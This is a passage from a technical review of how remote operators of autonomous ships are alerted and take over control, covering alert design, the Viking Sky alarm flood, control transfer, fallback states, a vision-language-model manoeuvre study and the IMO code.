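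IMO asks that staffing cover degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, but it doesn't set a maximum number of ships per operator or say how to calculate one. Dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control a ship in an emergency until the emergency is over, which could take hours. A sensible test of the staffing plan is therefore to remove the people who would handle an emergency on one ship and check whether the remaining operators can still meet the deadlines of all the others.

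### What it costs to ask earlier

Sending the request earlier would address almost every problem so far, since a few more miles allow time for a slow or busy operator or a dropped link. But it would also lead to more unnecessary requests. The automation's predictions are less certain at 16 minutes than at 12, and many ships that seem to pose a risk at 8 miles will have changed course on their own before they are 3 miles away.

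A cautious design makes this worse. If the automation treats any ship within the trigger distance as one that might turn towards it, the number of ships that can set off a request grows with the area inside that distance. Compared with a radius of 6 miles, a radius of 8 miles covers nearly twice the area, and the 13-mile radius for a sleeping crew covers almost five times the area.

More requests also mean more overlaps, so past a certain point, sending requests earlier to give the operator more time makes the operator respond later. If every ship in the six-ship example sends twice as many requests, each request is twice as likely to arrive while the operator is busy, so overlaps rise fourfold, from about three every four days to three a day.

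Some of the extra time from an earlier request is lost, because people tend to respond later when they have longer. Going by the masters' answers, 4 more minutes of notice could slow the response by 3 minutes if the early request looks routine.

People also don't always act on an early sign of trouble. Porathe, drawing on an interim investigation report and other published material, describes how the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019. Between five and nine that morning, its generators had given 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, but each cleared within seconds and the ship sailed on. The next alarm came at 13:37, and the ship blacked out 21 minutes later. The crew had hours of warning, but an alarm that keeps clearing doesn't look like a reason to change the voyage. False alarms have much the same effect, and engineers on one of the hybrid ferries that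 Man and Persson visited estimated that nearly half of all their alarms were false.

A deadline can also be too short for a request to be useful. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe proposes that operators should make decisions about the next 1 to 10 minutes, and that the automation should take full responsibility for anything more urgent. He did not test this concept on operators, but the 1-minute limit makes sense. If the deadline is 30 seconds and the operator needs 3 minutes, a request only interrupts them. The 10-minute limit suits an operator in a control centre but not a sleeping crew, who need 20 minutes.

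Splitting the call in two solves part of the problem. At 8 miles, the automation could just call the operator to the workstation, which raises their readiness level and cuts the maximum response time from 9 minutes to 5. If the other ship turns away, the operator has lost a few minutes of a break. If it keeps approaching, the automation sends the request to intervene at 6 miles, when the need is more certain and the operator is already at the workstation.

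Early calls are a greater burden on a crew in bed. IMO wants staffing levels to take account of fatigue and leave enough hours of rest. Officers who get up twice a night for ships that then turn away will be more tired by the end of the week, and the 20 minutes the company allowed for their response may no longer be enough.

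## Designing the alert so that the operator understands quickly

In the fishing-ground example, the operator spent two and a half minutes understanding the situation, longer than on any other part of the response. A clearer request to intervene could shorten this time even if the automation sent it no earlier. If the request is confusing, the operator could spend the extra minutes gained by sending it early just trying to understand the situation.

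### What the alert has to convey

IMO asks that alerts give operators enough information to understand the consequences of a situation and decide what to do. A buzzer and the words "navigation alarm" don't provide that. Of the 37 masters who rated the alarms in their most stressful call, 11 found them ineffective. The table illustrates how a better alert might be worded in the head-on example, where the fallback has to start after 6 minutes.

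| Operator's question | Alert |
|---|---|
| Which ship is it? | Ship 3 |
| What is wrong? | Another ship ahead on a collision course, 6 miles away. Its intentions are unclear. |
| How long do I have? | 6:00 |
| What happens if I do nothing? | Ship 3 will move off its track and stop. |
| What else could I do? | Turn to starboard, slow down, or call the other ship by radio. |

The name of the ship comes first because an operator supervising six ships may still be thinking about a different one. The time left comes early because it determines how much the operator can check. With 6 minutes left, they can study the radar and perhaps call the other ship, but with 1 minute left they may only be able to choose from the options on the screen.

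The operator also needs to know what the automation plans to do, because one choice is to let it proceed. Stopping may be fine in open water but dangerous in a channel with another ship close behind. The alternatives come last because the operator can't judge them without the other information, but they still matter, as supervisors in the ferry experiment by Veitch and colleagues did worse without decision support.

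### Porathe's "quickly getting into the loop" display

Porathe proposes a screen that opens by itself when an alert goes off and contains only what the operator needs for that situation. It should show what is happening, how the automation interprets it, and how to override the automation. In his example, a ship is approaching on the port bow and should give way.

A chime sounds and the screen appears with an orange border, which marks it as a warning that needs no manual action. An icon in the top left corner shows the other ship as someone on the bridge would see it, so an experienced navigator can tell roughly which way that ship is heading without reading any text.

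Red pie charts then count down to the moment when the automation will make its own manoeuvre, a round turn to starboard. The countdown has to start when the automation sends the request, even if the operator opens the screen later. In the head-on example, an operator who arrives after 2 minutes should see 4 minutes left. The countdown also has to end when the fallback must start, rather than when the ships would collide.

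If the automation recalculates the deadline, the clock may jump from 4 minutes to 1. The screen should show the reason, such as "other ship has turned towards you", or the operator may mistake the jump for a fault.

A weather icon covers wind, current, waves, daylight and visibility. Visibility can change which rules apply, because ships that can't see each other in fog have no right of way over one another. An operator ashore can't look out of the ship's window and could easily miss this.

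The alert then presents the automation's analysis as a short text, a picture or both. The text might say that the other ship has to give way and that the autonomous ship should keep its course and speed. A chart or camera view can show the autonomous ship's planned route and the predicted routes of other ships.

The last element is a choice of actions. In an earlier sketch for a small ferry, Porathe shows the chosen route as a solid green line with a certainty score of 98. Dashed green lines show other routes that follow the collision regulations, and yellow and red lines show routes that break them. The operator can click on a different route or, as a last resort, take manual control. If the other ship announces a turn by radio, the operator can click on that ship's new route so that the automation takes it into account.

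Porathe wants the automation always to have a plan, and perhaps to be already carrying it out while the operator reads. He contrasts this with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked its speed sensors, the automation handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their displays.

The display is still a concept. Because of the pandemic, Porathe developed the 2021 version without interviews or focus groups. The 2023 paper contains a sketch but no trial, so it is still uncertain whether the display would save time. The countdown might also push operators to act before they understand the situation. Some officers in the Norwegian simulator experiment seem to have done so without a countdown.

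### Which priority a request should have

Chapter 13 of the IMO code says that alerts should follow the basic principles of bridge alert management, a standard that IMO adopted in 2010 as resolution MSC.302(87). The standard has four priorities:

| Priority | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to people or the ship | The ship has left its operational envelope and can't reach a fallback state |
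| Alarm | Needs attention and action immediately | Another ship is head-on, with 6 minutes left |
| Warning | Needs attention immediately, but not yet action | One of two radars has failed |
| Caution | Needs attention, but is less serious than a warning | A camera has failed in open water |

The examples are suggestions. Chapter 13 lists several situations of this kind, but mostly leaves their priority open.

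A request to intervene should be an alarm, not a warning, because a person has to take control. Although the automation is still keeping the ship safe and nobody has to move the rudder yet, an operator who may need 5 minutes to get ready and has 6 must start at once. Porathe's example is a warning, but there the automation has a solution and the operator only has the chance to change it.

An alert with too low a priority could delay the operator's response, since the masters in the survey allowed themselves about twice as long for a routine call as for an emergency.

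Requests that come from the voyage plan can start at a lower priority. If the ship will reach a strait in two hours, a warning is enough. The warning should become an alarm while the time left is still longer than the operator's maximum response time.

IMO wants high-priority alerts to be rare, but this approach would increase their number. The six-ship workstation in the earlier example would get 18 requests a day, or one every 80 minutes on average. That seems manageable, as long as the centre doesn't also give alarm priority to minor faults.

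#### Who should get the alert

In a centre that supervises several ships, the alert also has to reach the right person. IMO asks that workstations be able to group alerts by ship and, where practicable, that each situation trigger no more than one alert. Only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence the alert, although colleagues may see it on their own screens. If a generator overheats, for example, the engineer handles the alert, while the navigator can see that the ship may soon have less power.

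An operator's actions at one workstation should be visible at the others involved. Otherwise two people could each assume that the other has answered the alert. The master should receive alerts at all times. Taken literally, this would wake a sleeping master for every failed camera, so a centre should agree with the flag state on which alerts can wait.

### Whether an explanation saves time

Showing the automation's reasoning gives the operator more to read. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) examines the benefits and drawbacks for operators. In the study, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations of two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of *transparency*, which differed in how much they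 showed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

The navigators had better situational awareness and no higher mental workload when the display was more transparent. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. Complex traffic lowered their awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down at every level of transparency, though with a transparent display they still understood the system's reasoning well.

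The researchers advise care in using such displays where time is short. Their participants only had to interpret the information, so the experiment doesn't show how soon they would have been ready to take control. The display was also developed carefully with users, so one that simply lists whatever data the software has might do worse. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the project included observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five.

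Evidence from other fields is mixed and fairly thin. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports a search across safety-critical industries that found 17 controlled experiments. In one experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people managing several unmanned vehicles performed better when the agent was more transparent, and they responded no more slowly.

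*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three simulator studies with licensed nuclear power plant crews. Transparency helped in the two studies of automation for individual components, but not in the third, where automation carried out whole procedures. Automation that navigates a ship is more like the automation in the third study.

#### Spoken and visual requests from a drone

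Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether a request that includes the reason leads to better decisions. In their online study, 400 people, who needed no drone experience, watched videos of a drone getting into trouble. After a 10-second request, they had up to 7 seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying lower or landing. These are the results for the three main versions of the request:

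| Request | Correct choices, all 20 scenarios | Correct choices, 13 selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% |
| Beep, highlighted icons and spoken reason | 57.3% | 67.6% |

In the 13 selected scenarios, noticing the problem was enough to find the right answer. The researchers picked these scenarios after looking at the results and ran statistical tests only on them, so the larger improvement is less certain than it looks.

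In five of the scenarios they left out, the drone had a damaged camera or propeller, an obstacle ahead and no place to land. Many participants noticed the damage and chose to land anyway, because the request hadn't highlighted the icon that ruled out landing. Similarly, if an alert on a ship highlights the vessel ahead but not the shoal to starboard, the operator may turn towards the shoal.

Participants who heard fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" were neither faster nor more accurate than those who heard full sentences, even though the fragments took about a second less to say.

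Participants took about 3 seconds to choose with all three versions, but the researchers started timing only after the 10-second request had ended. The study therefore doesn't show whether an explanation delays the first action. In a driving experiment that Gundappa and colleagues cite, drivers took hold of the wheel significantly later when an explanation came at the same time as the request.

#### How much to explain, and when

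The delay matters more when the deadline is short. If an operator has 6 minutes, 10 seconds of explanation is worthwhile to avoid a wrong turn, but if they have only 1 minute, it takes up a sixth of their time. The safest layout is probably a short alert that answers the five questions, with the full reasoning one click away.

The explanation can also come before the request to intervene. In another driving study that Gundappa and colleagues cite, people generally preferred an explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the request 15 seconds before it. If a ship first calls its operator to the workstation at 8 miles, that call could include the explanation. The request at 6 miles would then only need to add what has changed.

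*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, proposes software that estimates how busy the operator is and adjusts the amount, timing and form of the explanation. This could help, but an operator under stress would also have to cope with a changing screen layout. The review also found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust.

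Operators may understand an explanation and still not use it. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or watch officers. Participants imagined being a master whose officer had called them too late to an unclear encounter, which is close to the position of an operator after a late request. They found the assistant's explained advice easy to understand, but mostly said it hadn't changed what they intended to do. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the assistant was always right and most participants had already judged the situation correctly.

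### Viking Sky and the alarms that nobody acted on

A well-written alert can still fail if it is one of hundreds. Porathe's figure of 18 low-oil alarms on the Viking Sky comes from a 2019 interim report. The final report by the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA), *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), lists only four such alarms that morning, all from the same generator: one at 05:02, one at 07:04 and two at about 09:04.

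The lower number makes it easier to see how the crew could miss the pattern. The engine control room received roughly 200 alarms between 04:00 and noon, and the four oil alarms were about 2% of them. Another 88 were tank warnings that came and went around 08:45, probably because of a brief problem with one pressure sensor.

The engineers on watch acknowledged the four oil alarms and took no further action. Each alarm returned to normal within a minute, and the system then removed it from the screen. The watch changed at 08:00, between the second alarm and the third. After the accident, the company told engineers to ask about active alarms when they take over a watch, but this instruction does not cover alarms that have already cleared.

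Keeping cleared alarms visible for a few hours, with a count of how often each has returned, would help the operator. A count alone would have ranked the 88 tank warnings far above the four oil alarms, so the system also has to treat warnings with a common cause as one event and give more weight to a fault that keeps coming back. A request to intervene should likewise stay visible after its cause clears. If the other ship turns away while the operator is walking to the controls, the screen should show this instead of going blank.

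#### Acknowledging an alarm without understanding it

At 13:37 the same generator gave an alarm for low oil pressure, which also cleared within a minute. Three minutes later, another generator gave an alarm for a very low oil level. An engineer acknowledged it, and it disappeared from the screen within 8 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to diagnose an oil problem.

Acknowledging an alarm shows only that someone pressed a button, so a control centre shouldn't count it as a response. Acknowledging a request to intervene should therefore silence the alarm but leave the countdown running.

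The engineers had some reason to ignore the alarms. The remote oil readings were unreliable, and the crew had gradually stopped trusting them. An engineer measured the tanks by hand that morning and found the levels normal, but nobody had told the crew what the correct levels were. A useful alert would have warned that the engines could stop in heavy seas below a certain oil level, but nobody had calculated that level, so better wording alone would not have solved the problem.

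#### A thousand alarms in ten seconds

Two generators stopped at 13:45. The crew restarted one of them, but at 13:58 both running generators stopped and the ship lost all propulsion and steering. About 1,000 alarms went off in the engine control room within 10 seconds, and the system didn't separate the critical ones from the rest. Even at 2 seconds per alarm, the crew would have needed more than half an hour to read them all.

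The engineers couldn't immediately tell why the generators had stopped. They needed 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running with enough power to move ahead, partly because they had never practised recovering from a blackout without a standby generator. By then the ship, with 1,374 people on board, had come within about a ship's length of running aground.

IMO's principle of one alert per situation is meant for cases like this. A single alert could have shown that all the generators had stopped because of low oil pressure, with the other alarms listed underneath. The company has since added a separate screen that shows only alarms related to a blackout.

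NSIA points out that engine-room alarms have no equivalent of the bridge alert management standard, and recommends that Norway propose one to IMO. The code for autonomous ships partly fills this gap, because its alert principles cover every system the ship needs to operate, but the code isn't mandatory.

Operators also faced frequent alarms before other accidents. According to NSIA, an engineer on the liner Queen Mary 2 was accepting about one alarm a minute in 2010, including several that signalled trouble in the propulsion system. About 36 minutes after those propulsion alarms, an explosion left the ship without propulsion for nearly an hour. At a refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

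### A clear alert with the wrong diagnosis

Combining a thousand alarms into one makes the operator depend on the software's diagnosis. Porathe acknowledges that a wrong diagnosis would fill his display with irrelevant information and delay the operator. A clear layout may make this worse, because it gives the operator less reason to look elsewhere.

A display might identify two slow vessels ahead as separate fishing boats, with a certainty score of 98, and suggest passing between them when they are actually a tug towing a barge by cable. A high score doesn't protect against this error if the software never checked for a tow.

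Seafarers surveyed by Jirak and colleagues worried about faulty sensors, false satellite positions and junior officers who would stop thinking for themselves. The survey contained only correct advice, so we can't tell from it how many participants would have caught a mistake. The officers in the Norwegian simulator faced some poor plans, but those who felt they understood the system were not clearly better at judging them.

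The best protection against a wrong diagnosis is probably to show the operator the evidence beside it. A camera image next to the alert might let the operator notice the towing cable, or at least the tug's towing lights. In a simulator test described in the review of 100 studies, an operator chose a more cautious and safer manoeuvre with radar data and a limited camera view than with radar data alone.

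If the automation can't identify the fault, the alert should show "cause unknown" so that the operator starts looking for the cause. An operator who is given the wrong cause may spend most of the 6 minutes acting on it.

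## Transferring control, and what happens if nobody answers

An operator who understands the situation still has to take control from the automation. The transfer can cause an accident if the operator and the automation both stop steering, or if they steer in different directions. If nobody takes control, the automation has to keep the ship safe without human help.

### The four states of a simple controller

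The controller that Rødseth and colleagues describe is always in one of four states:

| State | Who is steering | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The operator | The operator transfers control to the automation |
| Automatic navigation | The automation | Traffic becomes too dense, and the automation sends a request to intervene |
| Transfer control | The automation | The operator takes control, or the response deadline expires |
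| Minimum risk condition (the fallback state) | The automation, for example by stopping and holding position | The operator takes control |

The automation keeps steering after it sends a request to intervene, for another 4 minutes and 15 seconds in the fishing-ground example. Porathe sets a firm rule that the automation should never give up control to an unprepared operator.

The idle state has no such protection, because the automation isn't steering and can't detect that the operator has left. An operator who wants a break therefore has to return control to the automation first, and the automation should accept it only if conditions are within its limits. The IMO asks designers to document what must be in place before anyone activates an autonomous function.

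### Who has control

IMO sets conditions for a safe transfer in paragraph 18.2.5 of the code. Only one location can have control at a time, and both the ship and the remote operations centre must clearly show which one. The ship must not lose control during the transfer. The transfer also has to work in an emergency or when equipment at the centre has failed.

To meet these conditions, the automation should keep steering until the operator's workstation has confirmed that it has control. If the automation stopped steering as soon as it offered control, a lost message would leave nobody in control.

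Paragraph 16.5 covers the override, which lets a person take control without waiting for a request. It has to be simple to operate, immediate, and independent of the system it overrides, so it should still work if, for instance, the navigation software freezes.

Porathe suggests a joystick with a button on top that suspends the automation. He doubts that operators who rarely handle a ship could steer it entirely by hand, so he would normally have them set a heading and speed or drag the route on a chart. The automation would still move the rudder to carry out the operator's decisions.

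Christensen and colleagues chose a gradual transition for their research vessel, which they designed around the 2024 draft of the code:

command to the vessel = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator

When the operator moves the joystick, α rises from 0 to 1 over a set time. At first the automation's command has full weight and the operator's has half. If the two commands are equally strong but opposite, the vessel follows the automation until α reaches one third, which takes one second in a 3-second transition. That makes it hard to call the override immediate, although the delay hardly matters on a 5-metre vessel at walking pace.

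If the joystick signal stops, control gradually returns to the automation. This protects the vessel if the link drops, but it could surprise an operator who released the joystick to let the vessel drift. Participants in the live trial needed a permanent, explicit display of whether the operator or the automation was steering.

### Checking that the operator is ready

A hand on the joystick shows only that the operator is present, not that they are ready to take control. The centre can check both by asking the operator to acknowledge the request first, which confirms they are present, and to accept control later, when they are ready.

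Before the second step, the workstation could ask the operator to click on the ship that caused the request and choose which side to pass it on. Someone who can't do this within a few seconds probably isn't ready to take control. The question must vary with the situation, or operators will learn to click through it. This is only a suggestion, and a centre would have to test whether it identifies unready operators without delaying the others.

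Such a check can't apply to the override, which has to work immediately for anyone at the controls. An officer like the one in the Norwegian simulator, who intervened after 15 seconds, could still act that quickly. The check only stops the automation from treating people as ready because they have arrived.

If the operator is still studying the screen when the deadline expires, the fallback has to start anyway. In the head-on case, an operator who takes control 30 seconds later finds a ship that is already leaving its track and slowing down. The operator's original plan may no longer work, and letting the fallback finish may be safer than interrupting it.

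### Calling the next person

Ships already have a device that calls someone else when an officer doesn't respond. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) describe an alarm that runs whenever the autopilot is on, unless the master switches it off. It stays silent for a set period of 3 to 12 minutes, which starts again each time the officer presses a reset button or uses certain bridge equipment. If the officer does nothing, the alarm goes through these stages:

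| Stage | Delay after previous stage | Time since silent period ended (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Light flashes on the bridge | – | 0:00 |
| Alarm sounds on the bridge | 15 s | 0:15 |
| Alarm sounds for the master or a back-up officer | 15 s | 0:30 |
| Alarm sounds for other crew who can help | 90 s, or up to 3 min on larger ships | 2:00, or up to 3:30 |

If an officer collapses just after resetting a 12-minute alarm, the master hears nothing for 12 and a half minutes. At 15 knots, the ship covers just over 3 nautical miles in that time. A request to intervene doesn't need the 12-minute silent period, because the automation has already detected a problem. A control centre can therefore use only the stages that follow it. IEC (2026), a draft revision of the technical standard for these alarms, keeps the same order, alerting the officer first and then the master or another officer.

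Whether the delays are short enough depends on the deadline. In the head-on case, the fallback has to start after 6 minutes. A second navigator at a nearby workstation, who needs up to 5 minutes to get ready, will be ready by 5:30 if the centre calls them at 0:30. If the centre waits until 2:00, they may not be ready until 7:00. The condition for a backup is:

T_DL > delay before calling the backup + backup's T_MR

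Here the centre has to call the second navigator within a minute. A master on a break next door may arrive too late even if the centre calls at once, but the call is still worth making because someone will have to bring the ship out of its fallback state.

The backup should work under the same master. The IMO wants a new master to be fully familiar with the ship before taking responsibility, and 6 minutes is hardly enough for that.

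On cargo ships, the watch alarm may call the master and the other crew at the same time. A centre with a short deadline could do the same, though this would disturb more people. The centre's alarms have to reach people who can get to the controls. EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, lists the operators' ability to gather on the bridge when required as a separate risk control.

Some details of the watch alarm are worth copying. The officer can cancel it only from places on the bridge with a proper view outside, and holding the button down doesn't delay the next alarm. The alarm in the cabins has to be loud enough to wake people. The watch alarm's power supply is less worth copying, because a request to intervene should still get through during a blackout. IMO requires a battery for the emergency call button and the fault indicator, but the alarm sequence itself can depend on the ship's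 main power.

### Choosing a fallback state

If nobody takes control in time, the ship enters a fallback state. IMO asks designers to define in advance how the ship enters it, stays there safely and recovers, and to make the whole procedure testable. Each common choice has its own needs and dangers:

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Working engine and steering, and enough speed for the rudder to work | In strong wind or current, or ahead of faster ships |
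| Stop | Room to lose speed | In a narrow channel, or where wind or current sets towards the shore |
| Hold position | Thrusters, power and a reliable position | In weather too strong for the thrusters, or in another ship's path |
| Anchor | Low speed, shallow water, a seabed that holds the anchor and room to swing | Over cables or pipelines, in a shipping lane or in a storm |

None of these is safe everywhere. Rødseth and colleagues use the term "minimum risk condition" because a fully safe condition may not exist, for example when a ship's engine has stopped at sea. A study for EMSA uses "safe(r)" for the same reason. For road vehicles, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than people accept for a safe state. The code for ships is stricter because under it a fallback state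 shouldn't result in an intolerable risk. If stopping in a particular channel would create such a risk, the designer has to find another fallback or keep a person at the controls there.

The choice of fallback therefore has to change along the route. A ship might stop in open water but continue slowly through a channel until it reaches a wider area. IMO wants the ship's official record to list its fallback states, the conditions for each and any order of preference. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need to have more than one independent fallback available at any time. Stopping with reverse thrust and holding position aren't independent if both need the same generators. An anchor that drops under its own weight could still work in a blackout, but only in shallow enough water.

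The Viking Sky had a similar problem in 2019, when it lost power in a storm. The ship dropped both anchors but kept drifting towards the shore. According to Porathe, a safety function caused the blackout by shutting down the generators to protect them from damage. That was a reasonable fallback for the generators, but it endangered the ship, which had sheltered water half an hour away. Porathe would have let the crew postpone the shutdown and risk damaging the engines. Designers therefore have to check how each machine's protective functions affect the whole ship.

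If the ship can't reach any fallback state, it should alert its operators, and the company's contingency plans apply. These may involve a tug. IMO wants autonomous ships to have emergency towing gear that works remotely or automatically if there is no other quick way to deploy it.

#### Leaving the fallback state

A fallback state can also have a deadline. If a ship holds position on batteries that last 40 minutes, someone has to take over within those 40 minutes. The people who missed the first request may have time to meet this second deadline.

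In the four-state controller, the ship stays in the fallback until an operator takes control. Under EU road rules, however, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition once its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). A self-check isn't enough for a ship that got no answer. Even if the traffic has cleared, the next request will also go unanswered if the operator is still absent.

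### When the request can't arrive

A ship that gets no answer can't distinguish a slow operator from a message that never arrived. The centre's computer should therefore confirm automatically that it has received each request. If no confirmation comes within a few seconds, the ship can try another channel or call anyone on board.

How long the ship should wait for the link to return depends on how long the operator needs to get ready. In the head-on case, an operator at a workstation needs up to 5 of the 6 minutes, so they should still be ready in time if the link returns within 1 minute. After that, the ship can no longer count on the operator being ready in time, and it may be better to start the fallback when the other ship is 5.5 miles away than to wait until it is 3 miles away.

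Under paragraph 17.2.9, a ship with a weak or lost link should enter a fallback state only "when necessary", so a ship on an empty sea doesn't have to stop for every short outage. IMO also asks that the most important messages go first when the link is weak. A short request may get through even when there isn't enough capacity for video.

The code is stricter after a security incident. If the incident cuts communication, the ship should enter a fallback state and stay there until secure control is possible again. If attackers may have compromised the centre, the ship shouldn't accept the centre's commands, even if they arrive intact.

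The link can also fail after the operator has taken control, which may be worse. Suppose the operator in the head-on case takes over after 5 minutes and 30 seconds and is still steering straight ahead at 7 minutes, when the ships are 2.5 miles apart. The operator can still turn, because the turn has to begin by 2 miles, but the automatic fallback had to begin by 3. If the link fails then, neither the operator nor the automation has a manoeuvre that is sure to work. A remote operator should therefore begin the turn before the 6 minutes are up, or let the fallback run.

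### Gaining time

The ship can sometimes extend the deadline by slowing down while it waits. In the head-on case, the deadline was 6 minutes for a ship doing 15 knots and 9 minutes for one doing 5 knots. A ship that slows to 5 knots only after sending the request may not gain all 3 extra minutes, for three reasons.

Ships lose speed slowly. If the ship takes 6 minutes to slow down at a steady rate, the distance between the two ships shrinks by 2.5 miles in that time. Closing the last half mile before the fallback has to start takes another 1.5 minutes, so the deadline is 7.5 minutes and the gain is only half what it would be if the ship slowed instantly.

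**The fallback may need to start at a different distance.** The ships approach each other more slowly, which allows a later start. But a slow ship responds less to its rudder and takes longer to move out of the way. If the fallback now has to start at 4 miles, even an instant drop to 5 knots gives a deadline of 6 minutes, so slowing down gains no time.

**The collision regulations still apply.** In a head-on encounter, they require both ships to turn to starboard, and a ship that only slows down may confuse the other crew. In some other encounters, they require one ship to keep its course and speed. If that ship slows down early, it could disrupt the other crew's plan.

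Slowing down works better when the danger doesn't move. A ship heading at 12 knots toward a shoal 3 miles away has 10 minutes before it must start its fallback, a mile from the shoal. At 6 knots it would have 20 minutes, again ignoring the time it takes to slow down. A ship approaching a fishing ground could likewise slow down before it sends the request.

The designer can include the extra minutes gained by slowing down in the response deadline only if the ship can always slow down. If a faster ship might be close behind, the designer has to set the deadline as if the ship will keep its speed.

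### Letting a vision-language model choose

Slowing down or stopping can be the wrong response if the danger depends on what an object means, as with a flag that marks divers in the water. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could pick a cautious manoeuvre to use between the alert and the takeover.

The system takes one camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths on it, all on open water. The model receives this image, chooses one path or holding position, and gives a short reason that the operator can read. The vessel then follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears. If the model takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the vessel holds position. The voyage plan stays the same because only the master may approve changes to it.

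The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and signs with an image editor. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% or more of them accepted it. The models and two simple rules did as follows:

| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices | Typical delay |
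|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| A faster model | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

Each model answered three times per scene, and the majority answer counted. The most accurate model did better than holding position, but with only 40 scenes the difference is uncertain. It also chose something outside the acceptable options in 13 scenes, which is a lot for a system that acts when nobody else is in control.

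The models described scenes better than they chose paths. Their most common mistakes were overlooking a diver's flag or a distant swimmer, or mistaking one for a buoy. They handled fires better: in ten simulated fire scenes, the chosen path took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping its course brought it 4.3 metres closer.

The sea trial then tested the whole sequence with five participants, using a diver's flag on a buoy as the hazard. A researcher raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose. All five participants took control from the centre and brought the vessel safely to a dock, although three had never driven a boat. The trial showed that the parts work together, but it did not test a real alert or a different hazard.

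The system has only a forward camera, so it can't choose a path behind the vessel. It chooses a path once and doesn't revise that choice if the swimmer or another boat moves. The researchers didn't test it at night or in rain. Models newer than those of 2025 may be faster and more accurate, but they would still have only one image to work from.

The tests also started with the vessel at rest, so it travelled no distance during a 30-second delay. A ship at 16 knots would travel about 250 metres before the model had chosen a response. The ship would need a simpler response for those first seconds, such as slowing down, and the designer would have to show that this is safe too.

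## Testing the arrangement and getting it approved

Before the ship enters service, its company has to convince the flag state that operators will be ready to intervene in time. Flag states can now judge this against an international code, but the code contains no target response time, so the company has to propose one and provide evidence for it.

### What the IMO code covers

IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and governments can apply it voluntarily from 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS (the main international convention on ship safety) and their remote operations centres. A flag state uses it where existing rules don't fit the ship's autonomous or remote functions. It doesn't cover passenger ferries, although much of the research on remote operators has used them.

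The general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". For takeovers, paragraph 8.7.4 calls for "ample time and sufficient information". Paragraph 10.7 calls for software that lets operators take over in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption.

A single number would suit few ships, but without one, two flag states can look at the same six minutes and reach different decisions.

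A binding version is still years away. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary code takes effect |
| December 2026 | IMO's safety committee is due to work on a framework for the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory code begins |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory code |
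| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

In the experience-building phase, IMO will collect and analyse data on how the voluntary code works in practice. IMO's revised road map includes a check on whether the mandatory code is mature enough, which could change when it enters into force. Several delegations told IMO's committee that 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal to cover human-automation interaction until the experience-building phase. A company that applies now therefore can't expect IMO to set a numerical response deadline soon.

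### Who asks for a stated takeover time

The clearest requirement is in *自動運航船安全基準の修正案*, a revised draft safety standard from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). When the automation leaves its operational design domain, or is expected to, the ship must be able to hand over to its crew promptly, and there must be a clear figure for how long the crew need to complete the takeover. When asked whether this meant the computer's processing time, the ministry replied that it meant the time a person normally needs.

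The time a person normally needs is not a maximum, so a company could satisfy that answer's wording by entering the average of 2.9 minutes from the masters' survey. The Japanese figure also runs until the takeover is complete, so it includes the seconds needed to take control, which the maximum response time excludes. Anyone comparing the figure with a response deadline should check both points.

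Under MLIT's older guidelines, designers should consider the handover time when they set the operational design domain, since a slow handover limits the conditions in which the automation can work alone.

Elsewhere, much depends on the classification society, a company that writes technical rules for ships and often inspects them on a flag state's behalf. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the Norwegian society DNV, Kasimatis expects approvals to remain case by case. DNV has frameworks for working out what evidence a particular project needs to show that it meets the code's goals, including frameworks for remote operations and operator competence. Kasimatis still counts human oversight and intervention among the open questions.

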